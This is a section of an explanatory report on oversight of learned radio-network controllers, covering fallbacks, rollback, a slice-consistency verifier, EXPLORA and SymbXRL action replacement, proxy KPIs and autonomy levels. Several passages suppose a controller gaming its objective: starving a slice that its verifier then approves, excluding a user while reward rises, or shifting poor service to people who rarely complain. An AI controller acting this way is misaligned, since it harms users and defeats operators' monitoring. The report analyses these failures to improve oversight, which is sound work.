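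A fallback works only if it starts early enough. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes Simplex, a scheme that pairs a fast but unproven controller with a verified safety controller. A monitor switches to the verified controller when it predicts that the system is about to become unrecoverable. The paper's own design also checks whether the measurements are out of date and whether the action could still be undone.

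The fallback is often the last plan that passed its checks. In the design by He and colleagues, the near-real-time RIC continues with that plan if the language model above it stops responding. If the model's output is invalid, the system replaces it with conservative defaults and logs the event for the operator. Continuing with the last valid plan is sensible when conditions are steady, but the plan needs an expiry time. If the planner fails at 4:50 a.m., for example, the last valid plan may keep cells asleep through the morning rush.

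To roll back a controller, operators reinstall an earlier version. To know which version to restore, they need records that link each action and its result to the version that took the action, and to that version's data and settings. Lu and colleagues found no common O-RAN conventions for these records or for the interfaces needed for a rollback. On a network with several vendors, each xApp might need its own rollback procedure.

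Restoring a controller's earlier software does not undo the changes the newer version made to the network. A cell that the newer version put to sleep may still be asleep, with its phones now connected to other cells. If the earlier version only set power levels, it has no command to wake the cell, so the rollback has to restore the network settings too.

### A verifier that guesses the slice

Unlike shields, which need a rule, a check that Soundrarajan and colleagues proposed in October 2025 learns what normal operation looks like. It monitors the team's slicing xApp, which acts every 250 milliseconds, and predicts from one user's KPIs which of the three slices that user belongs to.

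The xApp treats each slice differently, so each slice's measurements have a typical pattern. Guessing a user's slice from these measurements is useful because the operator already knows the correct slice and can spot a mismatch. If a broadband user's measurements suddenly resemble a sensor's, the xApp may be misallocating resources, conditions may have drifted, or another xApp may be interfering.

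The verifier uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple comparisons and are fast enough for the near-real-time RIC. The team tested it on 10,000 samples for each of two versions of the xApp.

| Version of the xApp | Overall accuracy | Broadband users recognised | Machines recognised | Delay-sensitive users recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours broadband speed | 0.82 | 81% | 82% | 81% |
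| Favours short queues | 0.91 | 98% | 87% | 87% |

Random guessing would score about 0.33, so the patterns are real. The samples came from the Colosseum emulator. The broadband version had few, so the team used a generative model to extend them to 10,000. Because these synthetic samples imitate the originals, they add little evidence about unusual situations that the originals did not contain.

The error rate is also high for an alarm. If the verifier checked one user per decision and every wrong guess raised a warning, it would produce about 2,600 false warnings an hour at an accuracy of 0.82, and about 1,300 at 0.91. An operator would have to wait for the share of wrong guesses to rise well above its usual level, which takes longer than 250 milliseconds.

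The accuracy figures measure how often the verifier recognises a slice, not how many bad decisions it catches. Soundrarajan and colleagues state that the method checks for consistent behaviour and gives no formal guarantee. It compares the xApp's behaviour with what the xApp learned in training, which may not be what the operator wanted. Suppose an xApp learned to starve the machine slice. The verifier would treat very low packet counts as normal for that slice and approve them, and it would raise a warning if an update fixed the problem.

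### Replacing an action with a better one from the past

Two related systems both monitor the controller and intervene. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) places a second xApp between the slicing xApp and the base station. The second xApp keeps a graph in which each node records an action the controller took and the KPIs that followed, and each link shows which action came next.

The graph helps explain the controller's behaviour. For example, it showed that when throughput was about to fall, the version that favours broadband tended to change the resource blocks but keep the same scheduling rule, which surprised the team. Building the graph and producing the explanations took 2.3 seconds on average, while SHAP took 26 hours.

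EXPLORA also uses the graph to choose replacement actions. If a proposed action's expected reward is below the recent average, EXPLORA considers the actions that have followed the previous action in the past and substitutes the one with the highest expected reward, if that is an improvement. A variant selects for the highest bit rate instead. On Colosseum, with seven base stations and 42 users, such replacements raised the median bit rate by 4% and the bit rate in the tail of the distribution by 10%.

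EXPLORA treats an action as harmful if it is expected to score badly on the controller's own reward or on bit rate, so EXPLORA can correct poor training but not a poor objective. One result suggests that an objective may have been poor. For the version of the controller meant to keep delay-sensitive queues short, EXPLORA was set to choose actions with a lower expected reward, and the longest queues became much shorter. If the reward had captured that version's purpose, lowering it should have made the queues longer.

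Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025), in *SymbXRL*, let the operator add a condition of its own. Their system translates measurements and actions into logical statements, such as inc(users, Q4), meaning that the number of users has risen into its highest quarter. An operator can write a rule in the same form:

notSchedule(aₜ, 6),

which forbids the controller to serve user 6 at time t. When the controller proposes an action that breaks the rule, the system searches its history for a similar situation in which the controller left user 6 out, and reuses the action that earned the most.

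The team used recorded radio channels to test this on a controller that chooses which of seven users a base station with many antennas should serve at once. With no rule imposed, replacing weak actions with better past ones raised the median total reward by 11.76%, compared with 0.07% for an earlier method, Metis. The team then banned user 6 for about 500 steps. Deleting user 6 from each decision made the reward fall quickly below the original controller's, while searching through past actions raised it above that level.

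An override that changes only part of an action can therefore do avoidable damage, because the rest of the action no longer fits. But for those 500 steps, one user in seven got no service while the reward increased. The operator had asked for this, so it was not a fault. If a controller had excluded the user by itself, however, anyone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement.

### Measurements the controller did not train on

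Fulfilment reports have the same problem if they use the average cell speed that the controller trained on, because a favourable report then mainly confirms that training worked.

Missing data makes this worse. Suppose 1,000 phones are in an area at night and sleeping cells leave 40 of them without signal. Of the 960 still connected, 20 get less than 5 Mbps. The report includes only connected phones, so it shows 2.1% with slow service, and the network meets the 5% limit. If the phones without signal are included, 60 of the 1,000 have bad service, or 6%.

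Drive tests can find such gaps. Engineers travel through the area with test phones that record when the signal is missing, whereas an ordinary phone without a signal drops out of the network's statistics. The tests are expensive and cover few streets, and a test at noon can't detect gaps that appear when cells sleep at 3 a.m. Complaints cover more places and can reveal problems that no KPI measures, but they arrive late, and most people with a slow connection never complain.

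Distributions across users are easier to produce, because much of the data already exists. Ericsson describes monitoring by service, slice, area and individual device. But a nightly distribution doesn't show whether the same users are slow each time. If 50 of 1,000 users are slow every night for a month, they could be the same 50 people throughout or a different 50 each night. Operators need records that follow users or locations over many nights to distinguish these cases.

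It is also possible to test whether the KPIs reflect what users experience. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) starts from KPI records and a label for each that shows whether a higher-level requirement, such as good quality for a gamer, was met. Software then learns a readable rule that separates the good records from the bad. A made-up example is

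G[0, 10 s](delay < 50 ms),

meaning that delay stays below 50 milliseconds for ten seconds. In a simulated mobile game and on data from a testbed, the method kept its risk of error below a chosen level. An operator could compare the learned rule with the controller's target, and a large difference would suggest that the target is a poor proxy. The labels still have to come from somewhere other than the KPIs.

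To test whether the controller caused a change, an operator could run it on alternate nights and compare drive tests and complaints with and without it. These measures provide an independent check only if the controller is not trained on them. If complaints are part of its reward, for example, the controller could score well by shifting poor service to people who rarely complain.

### What "Level 4" means on a live network

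Operators usually describe their progress on live networks with the TM Forum's scale, which runs from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully autonomous). At Level 3, machines assist with decisions but people still oversee them, according to a report hosted by Nokia. At Level 4, the network makes the decisions itself.

A March 2026 TM Forum report, covered in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, found that a growing number of operators were declaring Level 4 in particular parts of their networks. In November 2025, the TM Forum had presented 37 certifications for progress towards that level. In Bain's *Accelerating Autonomous Networks*, 20% of surveyed operators reported Level 4 or 5 in selected areas.

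Yet in May 2026 the TM Forum placed the industry as a whole between levels 1.5 and 2.1 (ovr.news, *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy*, 2026). The figures are compatible because a level applies to a defined job, not to a network (Telecoms Tech News, *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, 2026). Level 4 covers "select scenarios" and only Level 5 covers all of them. An operator that ran one job at Level 4 and 19 at Level 2 would have a simple average of 2.1.

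These are mostly operators' claims about themselves. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* describes the TM Forum's evaluation tool, which 45 operators have used since 2024, as a self-assessment. A certification is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but an autonomy level describes who makes the decisions, not whether customers get better service. A controller that acts without human approval could qualify as highly autonomous even if it leaves users at the edge of a cell with too little capacity.

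Level 4 also does not imply a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The largest deployment in these reports is China Mobile's autonomous fault management system, which operates in regions with 660 million subscribers. It finds and repairs faults, which is a different task from choosing transmit power or slice shares. The subscriber count measures the system's reach but not how well it works.

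Claims about learned radio controllers in service are less well supported. Fiandrino and colleagues briefly mention traffic steering by Mavenir and handover management by Intel as successful industry uses of deep reinforcement learning. Ericsson, describing its own product, reports that a scheduler designed to follow intents has worked "in lab and field settings", but does not specify that the scheduler was learned. The measured gains from shields, EXPLORA and SymbXRL all come from simulators, an emulator or recorded channels. The *xTRUCE* test used real radios, but on a testbed without customers.

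### Which changes still need a person

Operators seldom publish a list of the changes that require human approval, so the best guide to which ones do is how often each kind of decision is made. Nobody can approve 14,400 slicing decisions an hour. Even if the software referred only one in a thousand to an engineer, a single xApp would generate about 14 requests an hour. People can realistically approve the intent, the limits on each action, the rules in a shield, and each new version of a controller, because these change slowly. They can also approve individual actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as shutting down a whole site.

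Soundrarajan and colleagues reserve human intervention for severe cases in which a model has failed verification, while milder failures lead to an update or removal. People therefore depend on the verifier to flag problems. If it checks only for consistency with training, a controller with the wrong objective will pass and no person will review it. Operators could avoid this by also sending an engineer a regular sample of approved decisions, together with the drive tests and per-user results for the same area.
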